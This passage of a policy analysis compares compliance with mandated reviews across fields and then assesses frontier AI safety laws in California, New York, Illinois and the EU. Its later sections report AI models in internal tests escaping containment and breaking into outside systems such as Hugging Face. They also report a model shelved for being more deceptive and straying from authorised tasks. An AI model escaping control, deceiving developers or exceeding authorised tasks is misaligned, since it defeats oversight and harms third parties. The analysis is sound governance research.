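| New York hiring audits | Employer | None | Low | No reported fine | Adequate* | 5% of sampled employers posted one |
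| US federal high-impact AI | The agency itself | None outside the agency | Partial | None known* | Unclear* | Under 15% of operating uses had complete entries |
| Legal review of weapons | The state itself | None in most states* | Very low | None | Uneven* | About 10% of treaty members have a known procedure |
| US trial registration | Mostly checkable rule | Journals | High | No fine collected | Adequate* | 88.4% on time |
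| US trial results | Mostly checkable rule | Hardly any | High | No fine collected | Poor at small sponsors* | 39.5% on time |
| US environmental review | Agency, subject to courts | Courts, until December 2026 | High for large projects | Cancelled approvals | Adequate but slow* | Not measured; few omissions on large projects* |
| New US medicines | Checkable rule | Pharmacies, insurers, border | High | Credible, seldom needed* | Strong | Not measured; nearly all* |
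| US e-cigarettes | Checkable rule | Weak | High | Seizures, few court cases | Overwhelmed | About 31% of shop spending |
| US pesticides, species consultation | The agency itself | None | High* | Court deadlines, few sales limits | Overwhelmed | Not measured; low for decades* |
| Chinese public AI services | Regulator* | App stores | Partial | Removal from sale | Adequate* | Not measured; high for large apps* |

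The coverage column records who makes the decision in practice. "Checkable rule" means an outsider can mostly work out the answer from public facts, such as when a product first went on sale. American environmental agencies classify their own projects, but judges can overrule them.

The table lists no blocking step for federal AI because the official who can waive the safeguards works for the agency that wants the system. The pesticide row covers the consultation on protected species, and the EPA can register a product without that consultation. Courts count as a blocking step for environmental reviews because until this month they could cancel an approval.

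Visibility is "partial" where the government publishes a list of systems but not the reviews. The sanctions column lists what enforcers have done, regardless of what the statute allows. The reviewer capacity column records whether the people who carry out or decide on the reviews can keep up with the work. Its evidence is the weakest in the table, because only the entries for medicines, e-cigarettes and pesticides are based on figures about workload or delay.

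Among the duties in the table with a measured rate, registration is the only one with a strong blocking step, and its rate is 88%. None of the others exceeds 40%. Visibility is clearly not enough, because trials become overdue and e-cigarettes remain unauthorised even though anyone can look them up. Letting the responsible party decide what the duty covers doesn't always lead to missing reviews. American agencies usually review their large projects, probably because opponents can challenge an omission in court.

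### Is the cause incapacity or incentives?

Treaties also impose duties that are hard to enforce, and scholars of international law have debated this problem for decades. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. Officials follow rules by routine and don't recalculate the costs and benefits each time, so a formula like the one above misdescribes them. When governments fall short, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time that large changes take.

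The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, supports the point about skill. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. Most of the rest were developing countries, and an expert group concluded that they needed technical help.

Chayes and Chayes use a secret review to illustrate unclear wording. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, but a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted such tests. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each planned test against detailed internal rules, and Chayes and Chayes say it did so conscientiously. The unit may have been right about every test, but nobody outside could check because the rules were classified. No Soviet lawyer had approved the rules, and the United States would probably not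 have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

Downs and colleagues think most governments comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals. The orchestra may still make few mistakes if it has switched to easier music, but that wouldn't show that rehearsals are useless.

In the model, two countries each start with a 100% tariff and promise to reduce it. Each would gain by cheating, and the other can retaliate by suspending the deal. With the assumed payoffs, the countries keep to a 5% reduction if retaliation would last two periods. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the same reasoning applies to reviews. Without enforcement,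 an organization may file a required short form but probably won't perform a review that could cancel a profitable launch.

Neither side has proved its general claim. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that they assume a tendency to comply and that no statistics could confirm it. Downs and colleagues rely on a model and selected treaties. The duties in the table divide roughly as follows.

Incapacity best explains the missing trial results, given how well reminders worked and how far small sponsors lagged. DeVito and Goldacre also studied two easier tasks. After adjusting for the type of sponsor and trial, they found that the most experienced sponsors had 8.7 times the odds of the least experienced of verifying their entries on time, but only 2.7 times the odds of registering on time. A blocking step may help inexperienced sponsors by ensuring that someone reminds them.

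Indian builders who started without clearance and importers of unauthorised e-cigarettes made money by not waiting. Incentives explain their behaviour better than inability to wait or confusion about the law, since most of them could have waited and a clearer explanation of the law would have changed little.

New York's employers and the federal agencies fit both accounts, since vague definitions let them choose and incentives influenced what they chose. Nearly all the employers that replied to the researchers claimed to be exempt, and some may have been right. If confusion were the only problem, we would expect many mistakes in the cautious direction too.

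A lack of money or expertise can explain only some of the missing procedures for weapons reviews. The EPA had too few staff for the number of pesticides, but for years it also had little reason to prioritize the consultations until somebody sued.

### Privacy assessments at two American agencies

Comparing agencies under the same statute holds the legal text constant. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US agencies to assess the privacy risks of a computer system containing personal information before they develop or buy it. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared how the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security handled the use of radio chips that can be scanned from a distance in travel documents.

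The State Department planned to put radio chips in passports. Its assessment was less than two pages long and didn't mention the radio technology. Officials had discussed the risk of strangers secretly reading the chips as early as January 2003, but they didn't order tests until February 2005, months after finishing the assessment. After public criticism, the department added shielding, encryption and a lock to the design, and the programme started a year late.

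Homeland Security wanted to put similar chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry. It produced two assessments totalling about 40 pages, which described the system, listed the threats and explained how the department would reduce them. Staff met privacy and immigration groups and used their comments in later assessments and in the design. White House guidance didn't require agencies to assess systems about foreigners, so the department did more than it had to. It dropped the chips in 2007 because they couldn't reliably show who had left the country. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the earlier scrutiny made that decision easier.

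They attribute the difference to three things that Homeland Security had and the State Department lacked. Homeland Security's chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the department's head and resisted attempts by the department and the White House to edit her office's findings. She hired privacy specialists and placed some of them inside the operating units, including the visitor programme. An outside committee of privacy and security experts also questioned officials every quarter. Courts had forced agencies to take environmental reviews seriously, but they played no part here because nobody had yet sued over a privacy assessment.

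Both departments produced a document, so the comparison is better evidence about the quality of reviews than about whether agencies do them. In fiscal year 2006, two years after the visitor assessments, Homeland Security had no complete, current assessment for 76% of the systems it agreed were covered, compared with 16% across the government. Kelly eventually left, the post stood empty for ten months, and a new policy office took over some of its authority. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of its covered systems, an impossible figure caused by a difference in terminology.

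Bamberger and Mulligan call their analysis preliminary. It compares only two programmes, so it can't separate the effect of Kelly's personal skill from that of her position, and it relies partly on an interview with her. But both programmes were under the same statute, and pressure from Congress and the White House was weak in both cases, so neither factor easily explains the contrast.

*Comments to OMB* (2024), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, reports that the FBI, the Postal Service and other agencies still failed to complete required assessments over the previous decade. GAO has made 62 recommendations to agencies for improving their privacy programmes.

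### How much the comparison can support

Ten duties are too few to isolate the effect of each feature. Even if each of the five features were either present or absent, there would be 32 combinations. The features also tend to occur together. The review of new medicines has a clear rule, several blocking steps, public records and well-funded reviewers, so its success can't show which of these matters most. Legislatures may also build strong systems where the public is most afraid, and companies in those fields might test their products carefully even without those systems.

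The table probably makes mandated reviews look worse than they are on average, because researchers and auditors tend to study laws that seem to be failing and rarely study requirements that everyone meets. Anyone who fills in the judgement cells also knows which duties failed, and may rate a blocking step as weak because uptake was low.

The uptake figures have different denominators: employers, AI systems, governments, trials and dollars. The e-cigarette figure is 31% by spending but would be about 3% by barcode, so the order of the rows by uptake means little.

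The evidence is still strongest for the blocking step. The closest comparison is between the two trial duties, registering a trial and reporting its results. Registering is easier, but the jump in registrations in 2005 is evidence that the journals had an influence. The tanker case also supports the importance of a blocking step.

The next feature is capacity. Almost all the evidence on it comes from clinical trials, and most of that evidence concerns the people who do the work rather than the officials who judge it.

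Who decides whether a review is required may matter as much as the blocking step, as the last row of the worked example suggests, but the evidence is thinner. Nobody has measured how often reviews were performed before and after a law moved that decision from the responsible party to someone else. The federal AI rules don't allow this comparison, because they changed the definition of a covered system but left the same agencies to apply it.

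Visibility ranks lower because publicity alone has achieved little, although journals would have struggled to refuse unregistered trials without a public registry to check. The main evidence on independent staff and outside experts is Bamberger and Mulligan's comparison of only two agencies.

The evidence is weakest on whether the size of fines predicts that a review is performed, because enforcers in these fields have imposed so few. The New York and clinical trial records show that authorizing fines doesn't ensure compliance, but not what regular fines would do. One exception is Ireland's daily fines over Derrybrien, which worked slowly.

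## What frontier AI laws require and where the comparison predicts gaps

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to manage the dangers of their most capable AI models. Unlike China's filing system for public chatbots, these laws don't require official approval before a developer releases a model. They therefore lack a blocking step tied to the review, the feature that best predicted whether reviews were performed elsewhere. But they cover only a few companies, whose public releases are hard to miss.

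### What the American laws require

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

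The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and internal use. But the act sets no threshold itself, names no test and specifies no result that would rule out a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for state legislators, *SB 53* (2025), confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose.

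Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will run an uplift trial before every release, and another promises to consider biological risks "as appropriate". If neither runs a trial, only the first has clearly broken the law. A developer can also loosen a promise and then has 30 days to publish the revised framework with a justification, so the law appears to let it release the model first and explain the change afterwards.

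The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If California's legislature had listed the best tests of 2024, developers would probably now be running some that no longer reveal much. California could instead have required tests for named dangers and left the methods open.

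When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none did. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. The act's fines apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could apparently release a very capable model, publish nothing and owe no fine.

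According to the committee's analysis, legislators responded to opposition to an earlier version of the bill by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and making risk assessments of internal models confidential.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 and copies most of California's law. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten subjects. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator. Large developers fund the office, which can write further rules on reporting and publication.

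A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but need not mention evaluations, so filing resembles a blocking step without checking that evaluations were done. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which gives outsiders a partial denominator. The act lets the office decide what else the statement must contain, so it could improve the denominator by also requiring a list of models. The published list will still omit companies that don't file because they believe they fall below the threshold.

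Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when the governor signed SB 315, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Registration starts in January 2027, and the framework and an annual independent audit become mandatory a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars financial ties between auditor and developer, prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the result, and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. These terms are better than those most auditors of hiring tools had in New York.

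However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, can forbid it to copy documents or take notes, and redacts the report before publishing it. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its framework and the related duties, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with a vague framework should pass easily. The audit is annual, so it may come months after a release and can't delay one.

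New York and Illinois copy California's requirement that developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internal deployment, normally every three months. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, while New York's office has to agree to one. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, but its framework must say how it assesses these risks, and ignoring that procedure would break the law.

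### What the European Union adds

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* explains that the developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer has not notified it, and it must publish a list of the models covered. These rules remove much of the developer's control over whether its model is covered, though the Commission still has to find out that an undeclared model exists.

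Unlike the states, the EU requires evaluations directly. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which tries to provoke dangerous behaviour. It doesn't specify which dangers to test for or how many tests to run. *Recital 114*, in the Act's introductory text, calls for evaluations particularly before a model is first placed on the market.

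A Code of Practice fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code requires a full risk process before major deployment decisions and significant updates, and judges that this goes "far beyond current industry practices". Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) reports that Meta was the most prominent developer outside the Code in May 2026.

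Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model, and to fine developers. *Article 93* of the AI Act also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Commission has to take the initiative, often when customers already depend on the product. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice of tool. It may also have too few staff. Christoph describes the unit responsible for these models as small and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 staff by 2030.

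It is less clear whether the EU's duties apply to internal deployment. The Act exempts some models that a company builds into systems for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that models with systemic risk don't qualify. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that exclusion covers a model that only helps a company's own researchers build its successor.

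| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration 2027, framework and audits 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Who decides coverage | Developer, using 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Developer, using the same test | Developer, using the same test | Developer notifies above 10^25 operations; Commission decides |
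| Evaluations required | Those in the developer's framework | Those in the developer's framework | Those in the developer's framework | State-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing |
| What blocks release | Nothing | A missing registration | A missing registration | Nothing in advance; Commission can seek withdrawal |
| Public | Framework, risk summaries at release | The same, plus a list of developers | The same as New York, plus redacted audits | List of covered models |
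| Confidential | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | The same | The same, plus full audit reports | Signatories' model reports, incident reports |
| Internal deployment | Summaries on a schedule the developer can set | Summaries on an agreed schedule | Summaries on an agreed schedule | Partly covered, with an unclear boundary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

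### Comparing the fines with the cost of delay

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Over 92 days, that is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes. A prosecutor might find several violations in one case, but it would take about 185 maximum fines in California to equal one day's revenue.

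The European cap is much higher, at 3% of annual turnover. That is about 11 days of revenue for a company with steady revenue, and Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The cap is lower relative to current revenue for a company that is growing very fast, because the European Commission's *Article 101* bases it on the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that was typical of the year, the cap on a fine imposed in 2026 would be about $168 million, or 22 hours of its current revenue. A fine imposed in 2027 could be several times larger.

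However, a developer loses less by waiting than its revenue suggests. Customers keep paying for the existing models, so a delay costs only the additional sales the new model would have brought. Serving those customers also requires expensive computing, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the quarter when it took in $17 billion. Some of the sales are delayed rather than lost, although customers who switch to a competitor may not come back.

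Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, and computing costs would take half of the increase (both percentages are invented). A day's delay would then cost about $9 million, and a week's about $65 million. A developer that cared only about money would rather pay a $1 million fine than delay release by a week for testing, even if it were sure to be fined. In Europe, it would wait only if it thought the chance of the full $168 million fine was above 38%.

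This calculation matters only if the review delays the release. A developer can often run its evaluations while it prepares the rest of the launch, and then it pays only for staff and computing, which a company of this size can easily afford. The developer comes under pressure when the tests are unfinished on the planned release date, or when a bad result requires weeks of work on safeguards.

### Seven predictions

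These features suggest how the laws will work in practice. The numerical cut-offs below are judgements, chosen so that an outsider could check each prediction.

1. Large developers will almost always publish some kind of risk assessment when they release a frontier model to the public. Everyone can see the release, and a report costs little. If more than one in ten such releases in a year still had no report a month later, this would be wrong.

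2. Disputes will mostly concern coverage and the wording of frameworks, for example whether an update is a "substantially modified" model or what a vague commitment required. Developers make these decisions themselves, as New York's employers do. The prediction fails if most accusations by regulators, employees or researchers are about documents that plainly never appeared.

3. Reports will come later or contain less when competition is intense. To test this, someone could compare releases within two weeks of a rival's with all the others, checking the date of each report and how many of the promised evaluations it covers. Finding no difference across 20 or more releases would count against it.

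4. Developers will loosen inconvenient commitments more often than they break them. Successive versions of the frameworks are public, so anyone can count the changes. Proven breaches outnumbering loosened commitments would refute this, as would revisions that mostly made the commitments stricter.

5. Reviews of internal deployment will be the least visible. No outsider can see when a company starts using a model internally, and the summaries are confidential. This will have been wrong if, by the end of 2028, public records show what share of internally deployed frontier models had an assessment before use.

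6. Illinois's auditors will usually find substantial compliance, and most of their criticisms will concern records and procedures. If more than a quarter of the reports from the first two years describe a material failure to carry out promised evaluations, the audits are tougher than the comparison suggests.

7. Regulators will seldom fine a developer over a missing or inadequate evaluation, just as the FDA has apparently never fined a trial sponsor for missing results. Fines against three or more developers by August 2028 would refute this.

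Some of these predictions test the comparison with other fields much better than others. The first would probably come true even if the comparison were worthless, because the large developers were already publishing frameworks before any law required it, as the California Legislature acknowledged in the act. The fifth follows almost directly from the confidentiality rules. The third is more informative, since a developer that tested mainly for its own benefit would have less reason to cut the work short when a rival moved. Events before December 2026 are a weaker test than later ones, because anyone making predictions now already knows about them.

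### Whether AI developers are a special case

One objection to the comparison is that there are few frontier developers. METR found only twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025. A regulator could contact all of them in a day, whereas New York City doesn't know which of its many employers use hiring software. Researchers and journalists also follow each major release, so they would soon notice a missing report.

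Developers also have their own reasons to test. They have to know what a model can do before they can sell it, and a model that helped someone carry out an attack could destroy the company's reputation. Many of the people who run the evaluations care about the dangers, and the California and Illinois laws protect employees who report serious ones. Firms sometimes comply with pollution rules far more than the fines alone would explain. If AI developers behave the same way, the missing blocking step may hardly matter.

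This is a good argument against expecting large developers to skip evaluations of public releases altogether, but it is less convincing about difficult evaluations. A company has most reason to run tests that improve its product, and less reason to run them when the harm would fall on strangers or a bad result would delay a launch while competitors went ahead. The voluntary record may also look good because developers chose what to promise and picked things that were easy to do.

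Aviation regulators had few manufacturers to watch, but that didn't protect the public. Boeing was one of the most closely supervised manufacturers in the world, and the FAA still missed what some Boeing employees knew about MCAS. A small industry can also be harder to discipline, because a government may hesitate to punish a company whose models its own agencies use. Close public scrutiny covers only what developers release. Internal deployment is probably better compared with weapons reviews, where a few organisations decide in private whether they have done enough.

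For public releases, the closest match among the ten duties is the American environmental review of large projects. Agencies seldom omit those reviews, and opponents mostly argue about whether they were good enough. Those opponents can take their argument to court, whereas the New York and Illinois acts create no right for private parties to sue over violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines.

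## How developers and regulators have behaved so far

Frontier model developers made safety promises for about two years before any law required them to keep one. The legal record is much shorter. California's act has been in effect for eleven months, and European enforcement began four months ago. The main duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect.

### The voluntary promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for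 protecting weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

The scores measure disclosure, as the count of posted audits did in New York, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its model weights without telling anyone.

Some companies also released models before publishing a safety report, or never published one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report and said it would not publish one because the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report on it about six weeks later.

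Google and OpenAI were in effect arguing about coverage. Neither denied that it owed reports on some models, but each gave a reason why it did not owe one on the model in question at the time. They may have had a point, since GPT-4.1 was less capable than other models OpenAI was already selling, and reporting on every minor release would be wasteful. But a company that decides for itself which models are "frontier" can also use that label to avoid an inconvenient report.

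Companies also changed their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May, shortly before releasing its first model under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Both companies published the changes, so neither broke a promise.

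### How many developers publish what the EU requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data they trained each model on. This isn't a safety review, but the requirement applies to many of the same companies, and outsiders can check whether a summary has been published. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for the summaries when enforcement began and reported the results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the newest comparison of what developers publish.

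It found 39 summaries and estimated that 20 models lacked one. That suggests about 66% uptake, although the first figure counts summaries and the second counts models, and one summary sometimes covers a whole family of models. Many of the summaries were recent, which suggests that some companies wrote them because enforcement was approaching. The researchers found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

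The researchers graded 38 of the summaries, and most were poor. The average was around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the websites it collected data from, which the official template calls for. Some summaries were hard to find, including OpenAI's, which was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

At least one of the missing summaries may be a case of null compliance. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, the company may not owe a second summary unless the differences are significant.

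### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote more cautiously in the safety report that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but was treating it as high anyway.

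Under OpenAI's framework, a high rating triggers several kinds of safeguards, including some against the model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against such behavior. That would have violated California law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides' arguments.

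OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that the model lacked this ability and concluded that the safeguards were not required. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model.

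The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could hardly be sure this model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, disputed that the wording was unclear.

OpenAI's case depends on measuring long-range autonomy, which it acknowledged it has no definitive way to do. It relies instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. So the company wrote the rule, interpreted it, and decided on uncertain evidence that the condition was not met. It may still have been right, and its interpretation is at least a sensible policy, since a model that can't act for long without supervision has less opportunity to sabotage anything.

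A court might be less generous, because judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it and could treat a safety framework the same way. They could also decide that it is unfair to fine a company for breaking a rule that has two reasonable meanings. No court has heard such a case, so nobody knows which approach one would take. SB 53 also bars developers from making misleading statements about their compliance, but legislators added an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the California Assembly analysis described above. OpenAI would probably rely on that exception if the state challenged its claim to have complied.

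In February, the state's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, his office seems to have announced no decision. OpenAI therefore has no official answer on whether it interpreted its own framework correctly, and other developers have no guidance on how precisely to write theirs.

In the summer, after the incident described below, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards against misbehaving models in large-scale internal use.

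### The July 2026 incidents and the reporting gap

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment, reached the internet and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar escape.

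None of this triggered California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but its category for a loss of control covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury, which an intrusion into another company's computers normally does not. While the bill was before the legislature, its supporters agreed to limit some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. That change spared developers from reporting every strange result in a laboratory, but it also meant they didn't have to report a model breaking into a real company.

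Outsiders learned about OpenAI's incident because OpenAI announced it. The company deserves some credit for this, although silence would have been risky because Hugging Face knew somebody had broken in. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before the hack. If so, a serious failure of control lasted for months at a company that journalists and researchers watch more closely than almost any other. OpenAI has since asked California to amend the act.

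The incidents happened during testing, so they don't show that the companies skipped their evaluations. But the tests were dangerous, and a law that requires a report by release day does little to prevent harm a model causes before anyone has decided to release it.

### Europe's first four months

The EU had few people to enforce its rules. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before its powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The figures of 36 and over 40 may come from different ways of counting. On July 31 the office announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies,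 but it is unclear how many will evaluate models (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

If about a dozen developers build the most capable models, the office's 36 people amount to three per developer, a far better ratio than New York City has for its employers. That may still be too few, because each developer can put many more people on a single release, and the office may need to test models as well as read documents.

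The European Commission had said beforehand that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It planned to keep relying mainly on informal talks with developers, but it used its formal powers within weeks.

Sources give dates from August 24 to September 1 for the first formal requests for information. August 24 is the best supported. It comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers that deal with the AI Office. Dates after August 26 can't be right, because a Commission spokesman was already discussing the requests that day. He said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

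Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes requests about copyright to all 30 and separate requests about security to selected developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler likewise says that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The size of this smaller group isn't public, but Virkkunen said it left out some of these developers because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

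The questions to the smaller group covered not only whether documents existed, but also what access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations. A regulator that gets honest answers could tell whether an evaluation had influenced anything, which is very hard to learn from a published report.

The Commission's handling of the July incidents shows how it moves from talks to formal powers. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On October 9 the office's Scientific Panel of independent experts held a special meeting on models that escape control. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January,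 but the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Formal proceedings could fail if the AI Act doesn't cover the two incidents. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The lawyers' reading would leave Europe's rules with much the same gap as California's, though for a different reason, while the Commission's would mean they cover more of a developer's internal research than any American law does.

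So far the Commission has moved faster than the comparison with clinical trials would suggest. It sent formal requests three weeks after its powers began, whereas the FDA's first known warnings to trial sponsors came about six years after Congress passed the law. The Commission had far fewer companies to contact, and the incidents had just been front-page news. It has not yet had to do the harder work of proving a violation and fining a company that will contest it.

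### Enforcement in California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted on AI, but apparently not under SB 53. In January 2026 he ordered xAI to stop the creation and spread of sexual deepfakes, citing laws against such images (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). The next month he said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

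By early September, California attorney general Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a report by Politico, lists the areas of law he was watching across the industry: consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and his agreement with the company from that year binds it to security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security.

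An agreement like that may give him more power over OpenAI than SB 53 does, because the agreement's duties apply whether or not a model has been released or anyone has been hurt. But the state has no such agreement with most other developers, and it obtained this one only because OpenAI could not restructure without official consent.

### Training and releases that OpenAI held back

The best evidence against the comparison is that OpenAI has delayed its own work, apparently without an official order. In August 2026 it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run of that training on hold for longer. It had also slowed work on a model called Astra because of the cybersecurity risk.

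In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

This review was genuine, and it changed a decision. OpenAI needed no official's approval to release the model, and California's maximum fine would have been trivial. The European Commission could have imposed a far larger fine or sought the model's withdrawal, but it would have had to take the initiative, and it does not seem to have used either power so far. A company that cared only about money might well have gone ahead. If so, the formula in the earlier section predicted too little compliance here,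 as it did for firms that meet pollution standards.

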